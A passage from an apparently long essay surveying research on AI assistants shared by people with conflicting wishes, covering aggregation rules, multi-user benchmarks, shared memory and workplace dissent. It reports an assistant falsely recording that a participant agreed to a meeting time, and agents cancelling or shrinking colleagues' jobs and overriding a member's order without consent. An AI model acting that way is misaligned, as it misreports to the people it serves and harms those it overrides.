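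Copying helped the company when the old code was good. Agents surrounded by secure applications wrote more secure programs than agents that started with an empty folder. An agent that ignored the existing code would avoid copying its bad practices, but would also miss the good ones.

Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style, which many companies would consider good practice, made them copy flaws more often. Warning them about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. Yet when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 percent of cases. Explanations given afterwards may not identify the true cause, but these agree with the controlled comparison.

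The purchasing assistant could behave in the same way. It might answer well when asked whether the controller's approval still serves a purpose, then send the next order to the controller because the last several hundred went there. Security flaws are easier to identify and remove than bad routines, though, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and no department has a stake in keeping the flaw. Sun and colleagues expect flaws to accumulate as agents write more of the code and people review less of it, but the experiments measured only single additions to a project, so they don't show whether programmers remove flaws faster than agents copy them.

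## Controlled tests of assistants shared by people who disagree

People who share an assistant can want different things without any of them being wrong, whereas a security flaw is a mistake by anyone's standard. The assistant may be unable to help one person without disadvantaging another. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how language models handle such conflicts. Most of the users were fictional, with written-out wishes, and most tests covered a single decision or a short series of tasks. These tests can show whether an assistant disregards a stated wish, but not how real colleagues would respond over several months or whether a company would keep a bad routine longer as a result.

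### Ten people and two report formats

Suppose a team of ten shares an assistant that writes its reports. Eight members prefer format X, and two need format Y because their clients' software cannot open X. The shared store holds 100 past reports, 80 in X and 20 in Y. The assistant writes each new report in the format it finds most often, then saves the report to the store, which creates the same feedback loop as with the purchasing records. The next 100 reports are all in X, and Y's share of the store falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, although two members still need it.

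Following the majority also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the group starts with Y, and switching to X would make each of the eight 1 unit better off and each of the other two 5 units worse off. The majority rule picks X, although the total change is 8 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −2.

A weighted sum takes those losses into account by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a weight, adding up the results and picking the option with the highest total. With equal weights it picks Y, but it would pick X if each of the two had less than 0.8 times a colleague's weight, so whoever sets the weights can decide the outcome. A third rule protects the worst-off by picking the option whose unhappiest member is least unhappy. That member loses 5 under X and nothing under Y, so this rule also picks Y.

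The rules come apart when the loss to the two members changes and everything else stays the same.

| Loss to each of the two under X | Majority choice | Equal-weight sum | Protecting the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | Y (X totals −2) | Y |
| 3 | X | X (total +2) | Y |
| 0.1 | X | X (total +7.8) | Y |

In the last row, protecting the worst-off gives up 8 units of benefit to spare two people a trivial annoyance. Maximizing the sum avoids this, but it requires the assistant to compare one person's loss with another's gain and rewards people who exaggerate. The main practical advantage of majority rule is that it needs no such comparison.

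Separate settings avoid the choice. The eight get X, the two get Y, and the team gains 8 units, less the effort of producing both versions. This works because the same figures can appear in two layouts. It would not work for a meeting, which has only one starting time, or for a budget, which the team can spend only once. In the purchasing team, two buyers can have covering notes of different lengths, but the team cannot sign a yearly contract for a part and also collect fresh quotes for every order of it.

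*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that majority voting and averaging suppress minority preferences, and that the harm adds up for people in the minority on several issues. Many members of a team can be affected. If a team makes three unrelated choices and a fifth of its members lose out on each, about half (1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent) lose out at least once.

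Assistants can also apply personal settings where they aren't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that applies the stored preference recommends fast tracks. When a stored preference had no bearing on a request, people recognized this 86 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 12 percent, even though it was prompted to check whether each preference applied. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better. An office assistant with the same weakness could put a board paper in format Y because the paper's author once needed Y for a client.

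### Who chooses the rule

When a task allows only one answer, someone has to decide how to combine people's wishes. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models make that decision without asking. Two people rated five options, and the model had to recommend one for both. In one case, they gave option C a 1 and a 9, and option D two 4s. C has the highest total, but D is best for the less satisfied person, so the ratings alone don't determine which option to recommend.

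Du tested 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half with real movie ratings. When the request contained no instructions on how to weigh the two people's wishes, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus simply recommended an option in 93 to 98 percent of cases, but the models differed in which option they picked.

| Model | Chose the highest total, invented ratings (%) | The same, when told to choose a method (%) | Chose the highest total, movie ratings (%) | The same, when told to choose a method (%) |
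|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

Nearly all the remaining choices favored the less satisfied person. The models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use, so poor arithmetic does not explain these differences. The differences also do not show that a model has a fixed policy, because the choice changed in 8 to 20 percent of cases when Du repeated an identical request. Given these differences, a company that switches models may change who wins its internal disagreements without anyone deciding to.

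The remedy in this experiment was for the user to say that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's wishes. With that instruction, the models almost never made a recommendation in these conflicts, and instead explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. They still usually made a recommendation when both people had the same favorite. But when the two had different favorites and both rules pointed to the same compromise, GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 1 percent of the time, so a team that used this instruction might get more questions than it wanted. The experiment also made the conflict unusually easy to notice, because both people had stated their wishes as numbers in the same message. The purchasing assistant would have to infer the conflict from old orders and a remark to a colleague.

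### Conflicts between ranks

Companies often settle disagreements by rank instead of by adding up preferences. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on serving several principals, the people whose instructions and interests an assistant is meant to serve. In their formula, the assistant should choose the action a that maximizes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

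where N is the number of people, Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Uᵢ also depends on the person's private information and level of authority. The assistant may choose only among actions that the organization's rules permit. This is the weighted sum from the report example with a list of forbidden actions added.

The benchmark has three tests. In the first, between two and ten people send requests, some of which conflict, and the model has to choose which to follow and then carry them out. In the second, the model has a restricted document, such as a salary list, and a list of people who may see it, while other users try to persuade the model to share the document. In the third, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. The table gives results for five of the models.

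| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets from unauthorized users | Serving authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

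All scores are out of 100. The first column is an F1 score, which is lower when a model accepts requests it should refuse or refuses requests it should accept. If a model accepts four requests and three of them are among the five it should have accepted, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 67 out of 100.

When two people's requests conflict, the answer key has the model accept the request of the higher-ranking person. In one scenario, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new model and an engineer wants to continue, and the assistant earns marks by following the chief executive. The size of the engineer's loss makes no difference, because the rules forbid any action that serves a lower-ranking person at the expense of a higher-ranking one. An assistant that held back because the engineer's objection seemed well founded would lose marks. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 97.3 therefore partly reflects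 how reliably it overrules junior staff. The test measures whether a company could rely on the assistant to obey its hierarchy, which many companies want, but a high score is no evidence that the assistant treats a dissenting member fairly.

Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy as a setting of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power. They think real authority should come from explicit rules that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

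In one additional test, the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the model was told that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in carrying out the requests fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent, which suggests that it partly went by titles. Such a model might favor a senior colleague's request over that of a junior buyer who was officially in charge of the purchase.

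The meeting test produced the clearest case of an assistant overriding someone. Six people were trying to find a time, and one of them, Rupert, said he could attend on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of critical system maintenance. The assistant, running on the old Llama-3-70B model, announced that the group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, told Rupert that the time worked for him, and listed him as attending. If an assistant with memory saved that outcome, its record would wrongly show that Rupert had agreed.

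Keeping track of several people seems to be harder for the models than finding a time. When one organizer spoke for everybody, with the same participants and calendars, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models that Yang and colleagues compared. Another language model played the participants in these tests, and using a weaker model for that role lowered success rates by 3 to 28 points. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail with real colleagues.

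### Facts that only one person knows

A group member may object because she knows something her colleagues don't. Psychologists study this with group decision tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, all members know the facts that favor a worse option, but only one member knows each fact that favors the best option.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels ready across a bridge, that East Town has shelter at the other end of a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each person also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was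 heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reachable by its driveway.

On three tasks of this kind, human groups were right 38.5 percent of the time after a discussion, compared with 60.4 percent when everyone had all the facts. The gap was larger for AI agents. Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups of agents were right 30.1 percent of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. A 2012 review of human studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

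A shared assistant could help solve this problem because it can read what each member has written, but long discussions do not fit into every prompt, so it has to work from shorter notes. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested which facts such notes should keep. Their benchmark, CrossProfile, has 60 invented decisions, each with four agents and 12 facts. Five facts support the best option, four are irrelevant, and three are decoys, which are true and relevant but favor a worse option.

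In one decision, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. The best choice is Ostrava, whose bid was about 8 percent below the others and whose engineers reach any ward within four hours. The decoy is that a rival, Hallum, has passed every safety inspection. Hallum also took nine days to answer urgent repair calls, which supports choosing Ostrava. A magazine's criticism of Ostrava's logo is irrelevant. Notes that included the inspections but left out the nine-day delay would be accurate but could lead the hospital to choose Hallum.

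The researchers kept the wording of the facts fixed and varied which agents knew them. Each group of facts was either known to all four agents or divided so that only one agent knew each fact. A model then made the decision from notes that could hold about 60 percent of the material.

One way to protect unusual knowledge is to keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned. In the classic hidden profile, where each supporting fact has one holder and everyone knows the decoys, this method led to correct decisions 90 to 97 percent of the time. When everyone knew the supporting facts and each decoy had one holder, only 18 to 40 percent of decisions were correct. Averaged over all the arrangements, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping facts at random (64.0 against 64.5 percent correct on Qwen2.5-7B, and 63.0 against 63.4 percent on Llama-3.1-8B), because a fact that only one person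 knows can be either what everyone needs or misleading.

Keeping the relevant facts first did better on average, with 72.6 percent correct on Qwen and 74.6 percent on Llama. But decoys are relevant too, so in the classic case this rule put them back in the notes and scored 20 to 32 percentage points below keeping the rarest facts. Perfect knowledge of which facts were relevant did not close the gap, which was 23 to 31 percentage points. Accuracy depended on the balance of the evidence that stayed in the notes. The two models were right about 76 percent of the time when the notes contained two more points for the best option than against it, but only 10 to 14 percent when they contained two more against it than for it.

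The notes also affected decisions through their labels, the names at the start of each line showing which agents had stated the fact. In the classic case, with every fact in the notes, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 points on Llama, 14 on Qwen and 24 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Shuffling the labels, so that they no longer showed who held which fact, raised it by about 13 points on the two smaller models. The models had apparently given extra weight to facts with four names beside them.

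Four names would be good evidence if four people had checked the fact independently, but here the researchers had given it to everyone. Similarly, four buyers on the purchasing team may all believe that the controller's approval prevents overspending because they read it in the same old email, while only one has noticed that the new software already blocks overspending. But labels can also help. When the widely known facts were the useful ones, removing the labels lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points.

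Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the ones companies could buy in late 2026. The two larger DeepSeek models showed the same basic pattern, but Imel and colleagues did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Better notes would not have helped in the agents' natural discussions, because the agents stated at most 2.4 percent of the privately held facts in full. Models that read the whole transcript did worse than models that read none of it. An assistant that only summarizes what people say in meetings would have the same problem if the buyer never mentioned what she knew.

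Removing names from notes would create a different problem, because the assistant could no longer tell whose preferences it had recorded. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated workplace conversations in which the right answer could depend on who was asking. The best system answered 46.0 percent of the questions correctly, and an ordinary keyword search answered 43.2 percent. The test was deliberately hard, as it included only questions that a competent search had failed to answer. Many memory systems handle a conflict by replacing the older statement with the newer one, which is reasonable when one person changes her mind but loses information when two people disagree. Together, the two studies suggest that an assistant should remember who wants what, but should not treat the number of people repeating a fact as proof of it.

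### Separate, shared and mixed memory

The report example suggested giving each person separate settings, and the same can be done with memory. The hard part is deciding what to keep separate. A shared memory can spread one buyer's tastes to everyone, but with entirely separate memories, each buyer's assistant would have to learn for itself how to get an order through the new software.

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using five invented users and seven agents, each a different pairing of a model with the software that runs it. The tasks were mostly programming and spreadsheet work. Users also had preferences about the documents the agents wrote, such as the date format and the order of the sections. The users stated these preferences once, in the first of three rounds, and the agents had to rely on memory after that.

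| Memory arrangement | Tasks passed in the last round (%) | Preferences followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 11 |
| Separate store for each user with each agent | 77.6 | 80 |
| One store per user | 80.4 | 37 |
| One store for everybody | 85.5 | 11 |
| One store for everybody, including personal details | 86.9 | 15 |
| Mixed, with a regular review | 89.8 | 89 |

Agents with a single memory store for everybody were much better at completing tasks than agents with separate stores, but they followed people's preferences no more often than agents with no memory. This is partly because the researchers kept personal details out of the shared store. When they included those details, the agents still followed only 15 percent of preferences.

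The mixed system, called MIXUA, chooses one of four audiences for each lesson: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, or everybody. It did best on tasks and kept nearly all the preferences. Separate stores were also less dependable over time than the table suggests. In a longer test of eight rounds, the share of preferences they preserved fell from 87 to 44 percent, probably because a growing number of task notes left less room for preferences in the prompt. MIXUA still preserved 76 percent at the end.

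*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ShareMem, a system that shares procedures among users but keeps each user's preferences separate. For example, it might share the lesson that a program needs consistent names and that the agent should look up the user's naming preference, but it would leave the preference itself in that user's store. On a programming test with four models, ShareMem scored slightly higher than separate memory, by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100. When agents also saw other people's preferences, labeled as hints, all four models scored lower than with ShareMem, and three scored lower than with separate memory.

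The approval rule is hard to represent in these designs. MIXUA has no level between one user and all users, so it cannot store a rule specifically for the purchasing team. Wang, Unal and colleagues name this as a limitation. The approval step is partly a procedure and partly a preference, since the controller wants to see large orders and some buyers would rather he didn't. A system like ShareMem might share the step as a useful procedure and keep the buyers' objections private.

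*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory, built by Microsoft researchers, in which a language model labels each entry as private or public. The model is instructed to treat announcements and shared deadlines as public and personal preferences as private, and it chose the right label 96.0 percent of the time on the researchers' own test. If the buyer told her assistant that the approval was a waste of time, this system would probably label the remark private, and none of her colleagues' assistants would retrieve it. This would protect her privacy, but the shared record would contain the rule without her objection. In March's model, an organization can correct its shared beliefs only by learning from people whose own beliefs differ.

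AIM also lets only the person who created an entry change or delete it, even if the entry is public. This stops users from tampering with each other's entries, but if the controller saved the approval rule and then retired, his former colleagues could not correct it themselves.

These tests measured whether preferences survived and whether private information leaked, but none included a practice that had become outdated for a whole team. *GateMem* (2026) also tested whether shared-memory agents forget what a user asks them to delete, and concluded that such agents were far from reliable enough for institutions.

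### One assistant for everybody or one each

Companies could go further and give each employee a personal assistant that acts only for her. This could keep the majority's habits from being imposed on her, but the assistants would still have to share budgets, calendars and queues, and they may do so badly.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers shared a queue for adding corrections to a product before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. The table shows the share of the best possible result achieved in the first two settings and the share of urgent cases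 handled successfully in the third.

| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator (%) | Opus 5, one agent each (%) | Sonnet 5, one coordinator (%) | Sonnet 5, one agent each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programming queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the computing setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With four users, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but with sixteen users only 10 percent did. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores. As in the report example, an action can raise the group's total while overriding the person it makes worse off.

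The fourth setting directly tested whether a group would respect one member's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, when four to sixteen people placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams of personal agents did. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the requested item.

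Agents' failure to pass on the request explains little of this. When a team completed an order, the request had reached the agent that placed it in 94 to 99 percent of runs. But that agent had read the request before ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time, because it could place the order without first reading its messages. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when the cases were rerun without the block. Putting one agent in charge of the final order made almost no difference.

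In the clinic, the researchers told the agents to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose to 95 percent for the Opus 5 team and 92 percent for the Sonnet 5 team. Both teams then did better than coordinators without the instructions, so separate agents can work well together, but only if someone has thought about how they should.

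The coordinator also had advantages that an office assistant would lack. It received every request in one place, had no long-standing habits in its memory, and served people of equal rank. An assistant that had learned from past orders that everybody takes a main course might well have overridden the person who wanted a side dish, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test this.

These results suggest that personal assistants are only a partial remedy for a company. Personal memory preserves individual wishes well when each person can have their own version of the result, as with the two report formats. But when one action affects everyone, separate assistants can leave a dissenting member worse off than a shared assistant would. A more promising arrangement would keep each person's wishes in a separate memory but have one assistant read them all before making a joint decision. That assistant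 would still need a rule for choosing between conflicting wishes.

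## Experiments and interviews on AI and dissent at work

An assistant that reads everyone's wishes before a joint decision can take into account only the wishes people express, and at work people often keep their objections to themselves. Researchers have studied this silence for decades. More recently, several teams have added AI to discussions between real people, mostly to bring out facts and objections the group would otherwise miss. These experiments can show that AI doesn't have to silence anyone, but not how often an ordinary assistant does, because most of the tools had the opposite purpose and none had learned an organization's habits.

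### Why employees stay silent

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that employees in many organizations widely withhold what they know about problems, expecting that speaking up will hurt them and won't change anything. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the article, reports that 85 percent of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed had been unable to speak up about a concern at work. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same figure from a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees, though the two studies may share some interviews. The figure includes anyone who kept quiet even once, so it doesn't show what share of objections go unspoken.

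Morrison and Milliken trace much of this silence to managers, who tend to dislike criticism, especially from subordinates, and to take agreement as a sign of a healthy organization. Employees can also exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the objection was the reason, whether or not it was.

Errors persist when nobody reports them, and managers may mistake the lack of complaints for consensus. An assistant that learns only from order records, which don't contain the buyers' objections, could make the same mistake.

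Any claim that an assistant suppresses dissent should be judged against this poor baseline. Suppose ten buyers object to the approval, but only two would have said so without the assistant. An assistant that discouraged both would silence two people, not ten. One that got five to speak would be an improvement, even though half the objections would still go unheard.

### Genuine dissent and appointed critics

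One old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option regardless of their own view. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem, and recommended a better one, than groups that worked from expert advice or debated opposing plans.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared genuine dissenters with devil's advocates whose own opinion the group either knew or didn't know. Genuine dissent led to more and better solutions than any form of devil's advocacy. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held.

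*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a similar result among 201 employees and managers. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor. Having members who truly favored different options did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests a reason: a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. This doesn't mean more disagreement is always better. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) notes that four decades of research on disagreement over strategy had produced no consistent findings about its effects.

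An AI critic resembles an appointed devil's advocate because it has no stake in the outcome. It also opposes whatever the group is about to do, so it can end up defending an old routine. If the buyers were about to drop the controller's approval, a devil's advocate would argue for keeping it, much like the critic in the simulated firm that never built a product.

### An AI on the junior's side

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help someone who disagrees with more powerful colleagues. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups and randomly assigned three people in each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". Each group held two 20-minute text discussions about invented company decisions, one on whom to promote to team leader and the other on which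 contractor to hire.

The instructions steered seniors toward a safe choice and juniors toward a bold one. Seniors would also decide together whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior had a reason not to annoy them. In the end the researchers paid everyone the same.

Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI was a GPT-4o agent that posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The agent still posted its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person. Only the junior knew that the agent was passing on messages.

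The table gives the juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| Measure | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe disagreeing | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied than without AI, and about as safe. With the relay, all three of their ratings were worse. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. The relay's one apparent benefit was that juniors typed more, but they sent no more messages, and the difference in typing was not significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

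The relay probably backfired because juniors saw their own objections ignored when the AI delivered them. The chat labeled its messages as coming from an AI agent, and some seniors gave them little weight for that reason. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior lost nothing when her colleagues ignored an objection the agent had generated, but when the objection was her own, she couldn't claim it without giving up her anonymity. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for her opinion and felt intimidated when it didn't. Others disliked waiting eight messages for the agent to post, or found its wording too formal.

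Something similar could happen in the purchasing team. The buyer tells the assistant privately that the approval is a waste of time, and the assistant asks in the team's channel whether the step is still necessary. The controller assumes this is a stock chatbot question and ignores it. If the buyer had asked him herself, he might have answered.

The counterarguments seem to have helped by making disagreement normal. One junior said that because the agent was also dissenting, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out", which fits Nemeth's point about breaking a majority's unanimity. But the groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80 percent of the time. Juniors can evidently feel better about a discussion without gaining much influence over it, so a company that judged its assistant by a satisfaction survey could miss that juniors were still usually overruled.

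Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and their preferences came from a script. The decisions had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure whether listening to the juniors would have helped the company.

### Reaching managers and feeling heard

The junior in the relay groups got her point into the discussion but did not feel heard. Tamme and Levin (2026) argue in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* that when an employee talks to a manager, two separate benefits usually come together. The company learns something useful, and the employee gets a sign that somebody respects her opinion.

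AI could separate fixing a bad routine from making employees feel heard. Suppose every buyer has a weekly conversation with an AI interviewer, which reports to the head of purchasing that the approval step delays orders. He abolishes the step without mentioning the buyers. The company saves two days per order, but a buyer who complained may still believe that nobody listens to her. If a kind manager instead hears her out and thanks her without changing anything, she may feel better for a while, but the routine remains.

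Tamme and Levin propose a randomized trial with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. One group would have no structured way to give its views, a second would have surveys and a human coach, and a third would talk to an AI agent every week. For three to six months, the researchers would track how many suggestions each consultant made, how many the firm adopted, how the consultants felt and how well they performed. They expect AI to be better at gathering and passing on information but possibly worse at making people feel heard.

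Tamme and Levin wrote this plan in February 2026, and a management conference accepted it for presentation that October. It offers a useful distinction and a way to test it, but it has no results yet, so it provides no evidence that AI listens better or worse than a coach.

It might be hard to separate the two effects even in a successful trial. Random assignment would make the three groups comparable, but whether a consultant feels heard would not be randomly assigned. A consultant on a well-run project might feel heard and also get a high performance rating because the project is going well. The plan also measures well-being with questions in the firm's team survey. If the consultants who are meant to have no structured way to give their views had to answer that survey, it would give them one.

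Some evidence suggests that speaking up is less futile than employees fear, at least where a company keeps track of the concerns they raise. Tamme and Levin cite a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 cases in which employees raised an issue through a formal process. The organization acted on 71.1 percent of them, and on 83.1 percent of the urgent ones. However, employees may not have raised the issues they thought were hopeless.

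### When sharing more facts is not enough

Even when people share what they know, their colleagues may not use it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task, with ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that each person's list favored Myloria.

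Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator that posted every 90 seconds. It had none of the facts, but it invited quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single message encouraging everyone to share information, or no help.

The AI facilitator got people to share more. Its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of those without help. But only 23 percent of its groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of groups without help and 30 percent of groups with a human facilitator. None of these differences was statistically significant.

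Missing facts were only part of the problem, because 63 percent of the AI-assisted groups would have picked Eldoron if they had simply added up the facts they mentioned. Across all the groups, each additional point in Eldoron's favor was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each additional point in Myloria's favor was associated with about half the odds. It took nearly two points in favor of Eldoron, the unfamiliar option, to offset one in favor of Myloria, the favorite. This is a correlation, but it suggests that new facts count for less when everybody already leans the other way. The groups still thought their discussions had been productive.

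*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with a newer model. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 monitored the chat but had no information about the candidates' qualities. It stepped in only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument would help. It wrote to everyone in some groups and privately to individuals in others.

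| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What members' own facts favored | The same wrong city for all five | A different candidate for each of the three |
| When the AI wrote | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Counterarguments from the AI | No | Yes |
| Pay for a right answer | No bonus | A bonus for each member |
| Right decisions without help (%) | 31 | 32.6 |
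| Right decisions with AI (%) | 23 | 56.5 |

Public and private help worked equally well, with 26 of 46 groups right in each case. Participants preferred the public version, and some who got private messages disliked that colleagues were seeing different ones.

The two experiments differ too much to credit the counterarguments with the improvement. The groups' starting positions may matter more. In each of Córdova's groups, three people leaned toward three different candidates, so presumably one of them favored the right candidate from the beginning. That gave the AI a real disagreement to work with, whereas everyone in Alsobay's groups started out on the same wrong side. A purchasing team in which everyone believes that the controller's approval prevents overspending is more like Alsobay's groups. The team with an objecting buyer is closer to Córdova's, and an assistant that kept her view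 in the discussion might do real good there.

Part of the improvement may have come from winning over a last holdout. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Winning over a holdout was good for these groups, since there was a best candidate and everyone stood to earn a bonus. On a question of preference, such as which report format to use, the same tendency toward agreement could lead a lone dissenter to give in.

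### What workers expect from AI in between

People who might benefit from an AI go-between don't always want one. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Emily that privately asks people how a meeting went and passes on their comments anonymously. Before the next meeting, it asks each recipient to set a goal, such as letting others talk, and to remember a time when they fell short of it.

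In a laboratory test with 28 people who already knew each other, participants said Emily had influenced their behavior and rated the meeting with Emily's coaching higher on four of five measures. Speaking time also looked more even, but that difference could have been chance. The coached meeting always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at working together.

Houtti and colleagues then ran a three-week study at a consulting firm with about 60 employees, introducing Emily in the second week. Ten people took part in the main comparison, and nine of them gave interviews. Most declined to send feedback and used Emily to reflect on their own behavior instead. They felt its questions didn't suit their meetings, and they couldn't judge a comment without knowing who had made it. Junior staff, who find it hard to criticize their superiors, saw more use for the system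 than senior staff did. Most of the meetings also had only two participants, so the recipient of an anonymous comment would know who had written it.

The senior people who decide whether to buy such a tool may see the least need for it. Ten people at one firm can't establish that, but they show why a tool that works among friends in a laboratory might go unused in an office.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined "manager clones", agents that learn from a manager's messages and past decisions and then act for that manager. Participants thought clones could attend meetings, pass on information and take over routine tasks. They worried about who would be accountable for a clone's decisions, and about losing trust and informal contact with the real manager. They wanted clear limits on what a clone could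 do.

These hopes and fears concern invented situations, not observations of clones at work. But a clone of the controller would closely resemble an adaptive assistant that has learned a bad routine. The buyer might find it easier to criticize the approval to a clone that can't take offense. But if the clone simply reproduced the controller's past decisions, the buyer's criticism would change nothing, and she would have a different common reason to stay silent: futility instead of fear of giving offense.

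### Suggestions that pull people toward a norm

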